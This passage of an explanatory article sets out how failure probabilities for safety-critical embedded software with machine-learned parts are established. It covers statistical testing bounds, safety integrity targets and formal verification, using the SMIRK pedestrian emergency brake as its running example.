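# Measuring trust in machine-learned modules of safety-critical embedded software: formal verification and statistical testing

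## Background: safety targets for embedded software and what a learned module changes

Embedded software runs inside a machine that it controls or helps to control, such as an aircraft, a car, a reactor or an infusion pump. It is safety-critical when its wrong behaviour can injure or kill. Before the machine enters service, regulators want evidence that such behaviour will be extremely rare. Engineers produce this evidence in two main ways. In formal verification, a tool proves that the software has a stated property for every input in a stated set. In statistical testing, engineers run the software on random inputs chosen to match real use and estimate how often it will fail. A trust metric is a number that measures how strongly either kind of evidence supports the claim that the software will not fail dangerously. Both methods developed around programs that people write line by line. Some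 embedded systems now contain neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, and it is much less clear what trust metrics mean for these networks.

### An emergency brake with a neural network in it

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, is a convenient example because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it and published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* together with its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and ordinary code divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the program passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A second network rejects images unlike the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections,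 such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the first network detects a pedestrian and neither check rejects the result, the program applies the brakes at full power.

Most purposes require only three of these parts: the neural network that processes the image, the ordinary control program that determines whether to brake, and the simple radar-based distance check. The network is the learned module, a software component whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data.

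SMIRK also has an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited it to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. At that speed the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, and a camera taking ten images a second captures about forty in that time.

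The brake can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for something that is not one, which the developers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking scored slightly lower on severity but much worse on control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. A network that reports pedestrians too readily is therefore also unsafe.

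### Why software that never wears out has a failure probability

Engineers in this field distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect in the requirements, the design, the code or the learned parameters. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when some input activates the fault. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, adopts the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie's definition of a fault as the established or supposed cause of a change in the system's state that may later make it fail. A fault can remain in a product for its whole life without causing a failure.

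Suppose the distance check divides by the closing speed without allowing for zero. The fault is there from the day of release, but the program crashes only when the car follows a pedestrian at exactly the pedestrian's speed, and it crashes every time that happens.

Rausand's lecture slides *Reliability of Safety Systems* distinguish random hardware failures, which come from ageing and stress, from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause and disappear only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. Software failures are all systematic, so replacing the computer and running the same program on it does not fix them.

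Where, then, does the probability come from? Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives the standard answer: the failure is certain once the right circumstances arise, but those circumstances arise with some probability. Write p(x) for the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the software meets in real use, and F for the set of inputs on which it fails. The chance that it fails on a randomly chosen input is then

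P(failure) = Σ p(x), summed over all x in F.

The code and the learned parameters determine F, while the environment in which the car is driven determines p. As a hypothetical example, if the network misses every child who crosses against a low sun, and one emergency in 50,000 is of this kind, this fault alone contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. If the same car is sold unchanged in a region where such emergencies are ten times as common, the contribution rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴. A failure probability therefore applies to a program under a particular profile, and is close to meaningless when quoted without it.

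Engineers use two versions of the number. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. It suits equipment that is rarely needed, like the shutdown system of a reactor. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, and it suits software that works continuously, like flight control. The emergency brake needs a pfd for missed pedestrians, because each pedestrian on a collision course is a demand, and a failure rate for ghost braking, which can happen at any moment of driving. Multiplying the pfd by the rate of demands gives a failure rate. If a demand arises once in 10,000 hours of driving and the pfd is 10⁻³, the brake misses a pedestrian 10⁻⁷ times per hour on average.

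### How small the numbers have to be

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and various industries have derived their own standards from it. It grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Rausand gives the bands as follows, where "low demand" means no more than one demand a year.

| Level | Low demand: average pfd | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
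|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns are related by the number of hours in a year, which is 8,760, or roughly 10⁴. A system that faces one demand a year with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and these two values are the upper limits of SIL 4 in their respective columns.

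The best-known target comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, classifies a failure condition as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which means it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

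Rushby shows how the words lead to the number. Take a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours.

Suppose analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, 100 in all. If none of them is to occur in 10⁷ hours, their combined rate can be about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Divided equally, this allows a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure.

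This calculation is only approximate. A hundred conditions, each with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, give an expected count of one catastrophe over 10⁷ hours and, if the events are independent, about a 63% chance of at least one. The target does ensure that any single condition has only about a 1% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, and the official wording applies to each condition separately. An aircraft type that sells in the thousands accumulates far more hours, so its margin is smaller.

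The FAA traces the number to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the probability of a severe accident at about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system at once, so the authority assumed a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, allowing 10⁻⁹ for each. An older European guidance text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, says the hundred was assumed "arbitrarily".

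None of this requires a manufacturer to show that a program fails less than once in 10⁹ hours. The FAA applies its numerical targets only to what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement. For mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, it accepts development assurance instead, because complex systems cannot be tested exhaustively. Development assurance is a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and testing, and the DO-178 guidelines cover it for software. But a program can still cause the catastrophic condition, which must still meet the 10⁻⁹ target. Rushby notes that it is unclear how meeting the objectives of such a process relates to reliability. He credits the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood with a solution, which is to ask how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that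 it will never fail however long it is used.

### Proof and statistical testing

Formal verification, as Rushby defines it, requires a formal statement of the claim, a formal description of the software, and a proof, generated or checked by a tool, that the description satisfies the claim. The description may be an abstract design, a detailed model or the executable code. The claim may be as simple as "this program never divides by zero" or as demanding as full agreement with a detailed requirements document. For the brake's control program, one might prove that for every distance d from 0 to 200 metres and every closing speed v from 0 to 20 metres per second, if the network reports a pedestrian and d < 4v, the program requests braking in the same cycle. If d and v are 16-bit numbers, there are up to 2³² combinations, about four billion, and the proof can cover all the relevant ones without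 running any. However, the proof applies only to the description. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, states that the certainty extends to all cases within a given model, but that the guarantee is only as good as the model.

Statistical testing treats the software as a black box and samples from its operational profile. Rushby requires the probability of selecting a test case to be exactly the probability of meeting it in operation. Ordinary testing rarely meets this condition or tries to, because testers looking for faults concentrate on unusual cases. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues generated pedestrian images from 4,928 simulated scenarios on a regular grid, with speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second in equal numbers, although few pedestrians run across a country road. Such a grid is a sensible way to search the domain, but a success rate measured on it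 does not estimate the pfd, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in operation.

Even a correctly weighted sample can miss rare events altogether, a limit of probabilistic checking noted in the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Rushby puts the lowest failure rate that testing can show in practice at around 10⁻⁴, and testing directly for 10⁻⁹ would take far longer than any project could wait.

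Statistical testing can estimate the failure probability that a safety target specifies, but it cannot demonstrate the stricter targets. Formal verification covers all cases, but it shows whether a property holds, not how probable a failure is. A program can violate its property and still be extremely reliable if the only input that triggers the violation turns up once in 10¹² demands. It can also satisfy its property and be unreliable, since a program that provably never divides by zero may still brake for every traffic cone. A proof would imply a failure probability of zero only if the property ruled out every dangerous failure and the proof and all its assumptions were beyond doubt.

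### What training changes

Everything so far applies to any software. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describes what is lost when training replaces programming. It covers only the easiest case, in which developers train the network on labelled examples and freeze it before installation.

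The first difficulty with a learned module is specifying what it should do. Their example is a function that finds the runway in a camera image. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look across all weather, lighting and sensor quirks, so developers collect millions of images and hope the data will supply the missing requirements. Detecting pedestrians poses the same problem. A tool can prove that the control program satisfies "if the network reports a pedestrian, brake". But the property everybody wants is "if there is a pedestrian, brake", and no formula over pixels defines when a pedestrian is present. Whether the requirements for a learned module are right therefore depends largely on whether the data represent the operational design domain.

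A learned module also breaks traceability. Aviation software standards call for links between requirements and code in both directions, so that every line of code is justified by a requirement. Conventional assurance relies heavily on these links. A trained network is a long arithmetic expression full of weights, and no weight corresponds to any requirement. Vidot and colleagues conclude that traceability can no longer show that the implementation is complete, and that the usual activities can no longer rule out unintended behaviour.

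Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is insufficient when the required confidence is very high, and that engineers need a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside. That understanding is hard to get for a neural network because its weights cannot be traced to requirements. Standards bodies have begun to classify learned software accordingly. Voting on a draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), had closed by May 2025. In draft text published by the British standards body BSI, the standard alone covers one "technology class" of such software, and it covers a second class only together with additional requirements from a separate document.

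Training also brings errors that involve no mistake by anybody. It picks one function out of a family, namely all the functions that a network of a given shape can compute as its parameters vary. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three distances between the function that training delivers and the ideal one:

- The approximation error is the distance from the ideal function to the best member of the family.
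- The estimation error is the distance from that best member to the one that fits the training data best. It arises because the data are only a sample.
- The optimisation error is the distance from the best fit to the function that the training algorithm actually reaches, since the algorithm may settle in a local minimum.

A team can follow its plan exactly and still ship all three. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality"), for hazards that arise without any malfunction.

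SMIRK's requirements explicitly allow such errors. Borg and colleagues require the recognition component to reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres, and allow it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise false alarms in up to 0.1% of images. At ten images a second, a network that examined every image and raised false alarms at that maximum rate would produce 36 an hour, while the limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. This calculation does not apply directly to SMIRK, partly because the program uses the network only when the radar has detected something less than four seconds away, and partly because it makes further checks before braking.

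The conversion is harder for missed pedestrians. One demand lasts for dozens of images, so a single miss need not matter. But consecutive images look much alike, and a network that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Borg and colleagues therefore also require that, in 99% of runs of five images, the component miss a pedestrian in at most one image. This requirement doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1% of runs, where a pedestrian could go unseen in all five images.

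## Failure probability: what statistical testing can establish

Calculating a bound on the probability of failure on demand from a run of successful tests takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but meeting the assumptions behind the calculation is harder.

### What a statistical test assumes

The method suits reactor protection systems best. Testers list the events that can require a shutdown, such as a failed pump or a loss of coolant, estimate how often each occurs, and simulate demands in the same proportions. This list of events and frequencies serves as the operational profile. Where inputs vary continuously, as in a car, testers can divide the input space into bins and give each bin a probability, as Haensel, Adriano and colleagues do in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020). They expect to revise those probabilities whenever the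 vehicles move to a new city.

A statistical test rests on four premises. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, take the first three from IEC 61508, and the last goes without saying:

- The test demands have the same distribution as the demands in operation. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that a simulator does not ensure this merely by producing events that could physically happen.
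- The runs are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next.
- Something detects every failure. Testers call it the test oracle, and it may be a person, a second program or a formal specification that a computer can execute.
- The program on test is the program that goes into service.

Reactor protection meets these conditions unusually well. The system normally resets after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state. The oracle is trivial because every simulated event should shut the reactor down.

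### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. The program handles one random demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a pfd as bad as p makes n so large that a program that bad would get through without a failure only with some small probability α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, and therefore n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

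Here α is one minus the confidence level. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ ln(1/α) / p, which is 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%.

| pfd to rule out | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

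Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more test demands, but lowering the target failure probability p by a factor of ten requires ten times as many.

The 99% describes the test procedure. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or worse has at most a 1% chance of passing 46,050 demands. This does not mean a program that passes is 99% likely to be better than 10⁻⁴, because if a supplier made only bad programs, every one that passed would be bad. To estimate how likely the program is to be better than 10⁻⁴, an assessor also has to judge how good it was likely to be before the test, which is the Bayesian approach.

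For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of demands, and the condition becomes e^(−λt) = α, where λ is the failure rate and t is the number of failure-free hours. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives about 46,000 failure-free hours as the testing needed to show a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours (a little over a year) at 99% confidence. For aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same formula gives 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

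### What one failure does to the bound

A tester can plan in advance to tolerate one failure. The condition is then that a program with pfd p shows at most one failure with probability α:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = α.

Allowing one failure raises the number of demands needed to support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence from 46,050 to about 66,400, an increase of 44%. Equivalently, one failure in a run of 46,050 raises the bound from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.44 × 10⁻⁴. The tester has to choose how many failures to allow before starting. Someone who plans for zero failures and extends the run to 66,400 only after seeing one has a 1.6% chance of passing a program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, rather than the claimed 1%.

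The larger problem is that engineers repair any known dangerous fault in a reactor's protection software, and the repaired program is no longer the one that passed the other demands. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the usual nuclear practice is to restart the testing from zero. Littlewood describes this as the conservative course, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount.

There is a more conservative one. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software*, took up the question after discussions about a reactor's protection system. Their answer is to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair achieved nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report the numbers for one case, in which the assessor starts with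 every pfd equally plausible and wants 99% probability that the program will survive its next 46 demands. The rule calls for 4,602 demands if none fails, 9,229 in total if one fails, and 13,855 if two do. (These are Bayesian figures, which is why the penalty for one failure differs from the 44% above.)

If the failure comes on demand 1,000, starting again requires 4,602 further demands, while Littlewood and Wright's rule requires 8,229. Their rule requires slightly more further demands than starting again even if the failure comes on the last demand of the original test. Starting again ignores the failure, which is the only evidence that the program, or the team that wrote it, was not as good as hoped.

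### Ten billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long such tests would take for flight control. They took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the usual aviation target. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy of the system on a test bench would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

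Even this much testing would give only a very rough estimate, because it is the time needed to see a single failure. Establishing the zero-failure bound at 99% confidence would take 4.6 times as long.

They also converted the target into a probability per input. A controller that reads its sensors 10 times a second handles 360,000 inputs in 10 hours, so each input may cause a failure with a probability of at most

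10⁻⁹ / 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Reliability growth models were meant to shorten the testing time. Programmers normally test until something fails, repair it and carry on, and the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. A growth model fits a curve to those gaps and extrapolates it to the latest repaired version, so that evidence from all the earlier versions counts. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.00077 with six removed. If the fitted curve continued, the program would meet the target after the removal of 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and at a tenth of a second per test it would take 340,000 years to find. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a curve fitted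 to six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude, which nobody can check.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing each one improves reliability less. In a military-style command and control program, the testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. In data from some large IBM systems, which Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

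Reliability growth models also depend on whether the last repair worked. Most assume it did, or average over good and bad repairs, and neither approach gives much assurance about a safety-critical program.

A second hope was to have three teams write the program separately and take a majority vote of the outputs, but the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each fails on one run in a million, two of them fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Testers could check the one-in-a-million rate for each version. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly figure could be anything up to about 10⁻². In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs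 are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testers also can't establish independence for a particular set of versions, because they would have to measure the rate of joint failures, which is as small as the rate they wanted to avoid measuring.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs, each quick to test, because the total testing time shrinks in proportion. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their 10⁻⁹ target takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives 10 inputs a second, about 32 years at one input an hour, and 16 days at one input a month. They give the exception little weight because slow systems usually need longer to compute each answer, and checking the answer also takes time. The exception does not apply to flight control.

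An emergency brake partly fits the exception, because pedestrians rarely step into the car's path. For a target pfd of 10⁻³, 4,603 simulated encounters are enough, which take about 13 hours at ten seconds each. But showing that the same software's rate of ghost braking is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 46 million hours of driving, which is infeasible.

### How far a clean record reaches

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in a way that does not depend on choosing a confidence level. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failure rate λ is constant, and the assessor had no reason beforehand to prefer one value of λ to another. After the test, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance that the program survives a further t hours is then

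P(T > t) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. It has a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000 hours and a 99% chance of surviving about ten more. A program needs 10⁹ failure-free hours to have an even chance of surviving another 10⁹.

One can object that nobody starts out that ignorant, since the developers may be good and earlier products of the same kind may have done well. Littlewood and Strigini accept the objection and calculate how much such a belief would have to contribute. Their assessor wants to be able to say, after a 1,000-hour test with no failures, that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test.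 The test raises it only to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

Some software products have turned out to be extremely reliable over years of use in many copies. The argument is that nobody could have known this from testing beforehand, not that such reliability is impossible.

### Modest targets are within reach

Practitioners still disagree about how much the 1993 paper rules out. Jones (2025), in a system-safety mailing list post titled *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, disputes a colleague's statement that, according to Littlewood and Strigini, statistical evaluation cannot establish SIL 2 to SIL 4 requirements. The colleague is right about continuous operation, where establishing even the upper limit of SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, takes 4.6 million hours of testing at 99% confidence. The claim is too strong for systems that act on demand,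 where establishing the upper limit takes 459 demands for SIL 2 and 46,050 for SIL 4, and a test laboratory can run that many.

The usual example of such testing in the nuclear industry is the primary protection system of the British power station Sizewell B, which contains about 100,000 lines of code. Published accounts of the testing disagree. Bishop and Povyakalo report 5,000 simulated demands in support of a pfd of 10⁻³, and 5,000 failure-free demands give a bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. Littlewood reports a test on the scale of 46,000 demands, but adds that the tests were not statistically representative, so they could not directly yield a reliability figure. According to Littlewood, the experts who weighed all the evidence agreed that it did not support the original requirement of 10⁻⁴ but did support 10⁻³, which proved sufficient when the safety case for the whole plant was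 re-examined. Sizewell B is good evidence that testing on this scale is practical, but weaker evidence that anyone has fully met the first premise.

Slides from EDF Energy (2024), which runs Britain's nuclear stations, list randomly generated statistical tests among the current ways to build confidence in such software. The industry has also kept its reliability targets within the range that testing can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which a plant's safety analysis could never assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so a designer who needed a lower probability had to add a separate safety system.

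Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues from defence work that even a rough estimate of software failure probability is useful. Suppose a system fails if a mechanical part C fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻². Analysts often enter an absurdly small probability for software failure, such as 10⁻³¹, which leads them to direct all the effort to C. If testing can support only 10⁻² for A, the probability that A and B both fail is 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C failing, so the effort should go to A and B.

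Ashmore's team also built an automatic test environment for a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and the oracle, an executable formal specification, took up most of that time. On a 32-core machine at this speed, the 4.6 million tests for a pfd of 10⁻⁶ take seven and a half minutes, and the 4.6 billion for 10⁻⁹ take a little over five days. Small programs do not even need sampling. Three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags have 2²⁷ combinations, about 134 million, and Ashmore's estimate is that such a machine could try every one within a day. An exhaustive test needs no operational profile, because it leaves no input on which a failure could hide. (A camera image has far too many possible values for this.)

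For a small function that acts on demand, the main obstacle to establishing a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ is that nobody knows the operational profile to one part in a billion. Computing time need not be an obstacle.

### A fault behind one rare sensor combination

A hypothetical shutdown program reads two thermometers and a pressure gauge. If one thermometer sticks at the top of its range just as the pressure signal drops out, the program discards all the readings as implausible and leaves the reactor running. If this combination occurs on one demand in 200,000 and the program has no other fault, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 5 × 10⁻⁶.

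A test of 46,050 demands has only a 21% chance of including the combination, so the program will probably pass with the fault in place. The conclusion that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ is still true even if the test misses the fault.

A mistaken profile does. Suppose the thermometers all come from one batch and tend to stick as they age, so that on the real plant the combination accompanies one demand in 1,000. The pfd is now 10⁻³, ten times worse than the claim, and nothing in the test results gives this away. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for such cases. If testers ran nᵢ failure-free demands of class i, and that class really makes up a fraction pᵢ of all demands, then to a good approximation

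pfd ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

In the worst case, all failures occur in the class with the fewest tests relative to its true frequency. If testers estimate a class's frequency at 10⁻⁶ but could be off by 10⁻⁴, the upper bound on failure probability can rise a hundredfold. In a worked example with 3,000 tests, one class gets 6 tests, or 0.2%. If its true share is 10.2%, the 95% bound rises from 0.001 to 0.04. Adding 300 tests of that class lowers the bound to about 0.002.

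Where the remedy applies, it takes few tests. For the stuck thermometer, 46 failure-free tests of the combination would be enough to support the 10⁻⁴ claim if the combination occurs with a frequency of at most one in 1,000, and the first test would expose the fault. But someone has to think of the combination before it can be tested, and if they had, they would probably have written the program to handle it.

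Testers can use a program's branches to decide which inputs to sample. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) give the example of a monitor whose fault can be triggered only when an input is 50 or more, which happens in about one random draw in 176. Their tool, DiSE, proves that the program behaves correctly for all inputs below 50, which account for 99.4% of the probability, and draws all its samples from the remaining 0.6%. On programs with rare failures concentrated in particular regions, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same precision. However, DiSE requires a known profile in which the inputs vary independently, and it is uncertain here whether sensors fail independently.

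Independence between runs can fail in two ways. If testers make up 46,050 demands by replaying 4,605 scenarios ten times with trivial changes, they have evidence for 10⁻³, not 10⁻⁴. And if the program mishandles the stuck thermometer only when it has been running for 200 days and a counter has overflowed, no number of simulated demands will reveal the fault, because each starts from a fresh reset. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic, and show how an assessor can avoid the assumption.

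The premise of unchanged software is hard to meet in a real project. In March 2024, inspectors from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2024), visited a test bay in Germany where version 1 of a reactor protection system was undergoing functional tests. Version 2 was, in effect, the version for delivery to site. Functional tests of an early version are a sensible way to find faults, but a failure-free statistical run on version 1 would not bound the pfd of version 2, because even a single changed line might be the one that discards the thermometer reading.

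The bound also depends on how many failures the oracle detects. If it detects only a fraction d of them, n tests with no detected failures bound d times the pfd, so the bound on the pfd itself is 1/d times larger, or twice as large if the oracle catches half of all failures. For a particular fault, d can be zero. An oracle that expects every simulated event to shut the reactor down would catch the stuck thermometer if it came up in a test. An oracle built from the detailed requirements might mark the wrong answer as right, because the programmers may have been following those same requirements when they made the software discard implausible readings.

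Outside reactors, even a careful person may be unable to say what the right answer was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To decide which, analysts have to simulate what the car and everyone around it would have done otherwise, so their verdict depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad also show that when a log records only that the monitor failed, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can end up with a dangerously optimistic claim.

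## Formal proof: what it guarantees and how the guarantee can fail

For a small piece of arithmetic, a proof that covers every possible input takes only three lines.

### A proof that an addition cannot overflow

Suppose an emergency brake like SMIRK has two radars, and its control program averages their distance readings. Each reading is a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 20,000 (200 metres). The program adds the two readings, stores the sum as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, and then halves it. If both radars report 200 metres, the sum is 40,000, which doesn't fit. On most processors the stored value wraps round to 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, so the average distance comes out at about −128 metres. The program treats a pedestrian as an emergency when the distance is less than four seconds' travel, so a negative distance always counts as an emergency.

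Testers who rarely draw a pedestrian beyond 164 metres could miss this. The programmer can remove the fault by capping each reading at 16,000 before the addition. The cap does no harm, because at 20 metres per second four seconds' travel is only 80 metres. The proof that the sum now fits goes as follows:

1. After capping, each of the readings a and b lies between 0 and 16,000.
2. Their sum a + b therefore lies between 0 and 32,000.
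3. Since 32,000 is less than 32,767, a signed 16-bit integer can hold the sum.

The proof covers about 256 million pairs of readings, but it establishes nothing beyond the theorem. The theorem is still true if one radar sticks at zero while the other correctly reads 100 metres, even though the average is then 50 metres and the car may brake far too early.

### How tools find such proofs

Abstract interpretation automates this kind of reasoning. It replaces the exact values of each variable with a simpler description that is certain to include them, such as an interval, and carries that description through the program line by line (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*).

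The simplification can cause false alarms. Suppose the programmer leaves the readings uncapped and computes the average as a + (b − a)/2, which can never be negative. An interval analysis puts b − a between −20,000 and 20,000, half of that between −10,000 and 10,000, and the final result between −10,000 and 30,000. The tool can confirm that nothing overflows, but it also warns of a negative distance, because the interval for b − a does not include the fact that a large negative difference requires a large a. An engineer has to deal with this false alarm by other means.

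In deductive verification, the programmer writes a contract for each function. Here the contract might state that if both readings are between 0 and 20,000, the result lies between the smaller and the larger. The tool turns the code and the contract into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. The solver treats both occurrences of a as the same number, so it can prove that the average is never negative. Programmers have more to write, especially for loops, which need an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. For a loop that adds up capped readings, a suitable invariant is "after k readings the total is at most 16,000k". This guarantees that the total of two readings fits, but the total of three could reach 48,000.

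The B method starts from an abstract specification instead of finished code. Engineers refine the specification step by step into an executable program and prove each step correct. The method therefore suits new software better than existing software. Engineers used it for the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris metro.

Model checking explores every state that a finite model can reach. It suits questions about control logic, such as whether the brake can get stuck between "armed" and "braking". When a property fails, it returns the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. The drawback is the number of states. Ten 16-bit variables have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so engineers often check a simplified model, and the result holds only for that model. Bounded model checking works on the real code but follows it for a fixed number of steps, so it would miss a counter that overflows after 200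 days.

A revision of the DO-178 avionics guidelines in the 2010s made it possible to use formal methods as certification evidence. Urban and Miné describe a set of tools for aircraft software, some in use and some under consideration. Frama-C proves contracts for individual C functions, and its solvers settle 95% of the formulas automatically. Astrée uses abstract interpretation to show that whole programs, up to a few million lines long, contain no overflows, divisions by zero or invalid memory accesses. CompCert, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, translates C into binary.

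These tools depend on one another. Frama-C's proofs and CompCert's guarantee both require a program with no overflows or invalid pointers, and Astrée proves that there are none. CompCert then ensures that what the other two proved about the C code also holds for the binary.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. The interval analysis above is sound but incomplete. Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable because, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide automatically and correctly, for every program, whether it is correct. Incompleteness takes up engineers' time, but unsoundness is more serious because it can put a faulty program into service. Urban and Miné add that many tools are sound only under stated conditions, for instance for part of a programming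 language, or for exact real numbers instead of the rounded ones that processors use.

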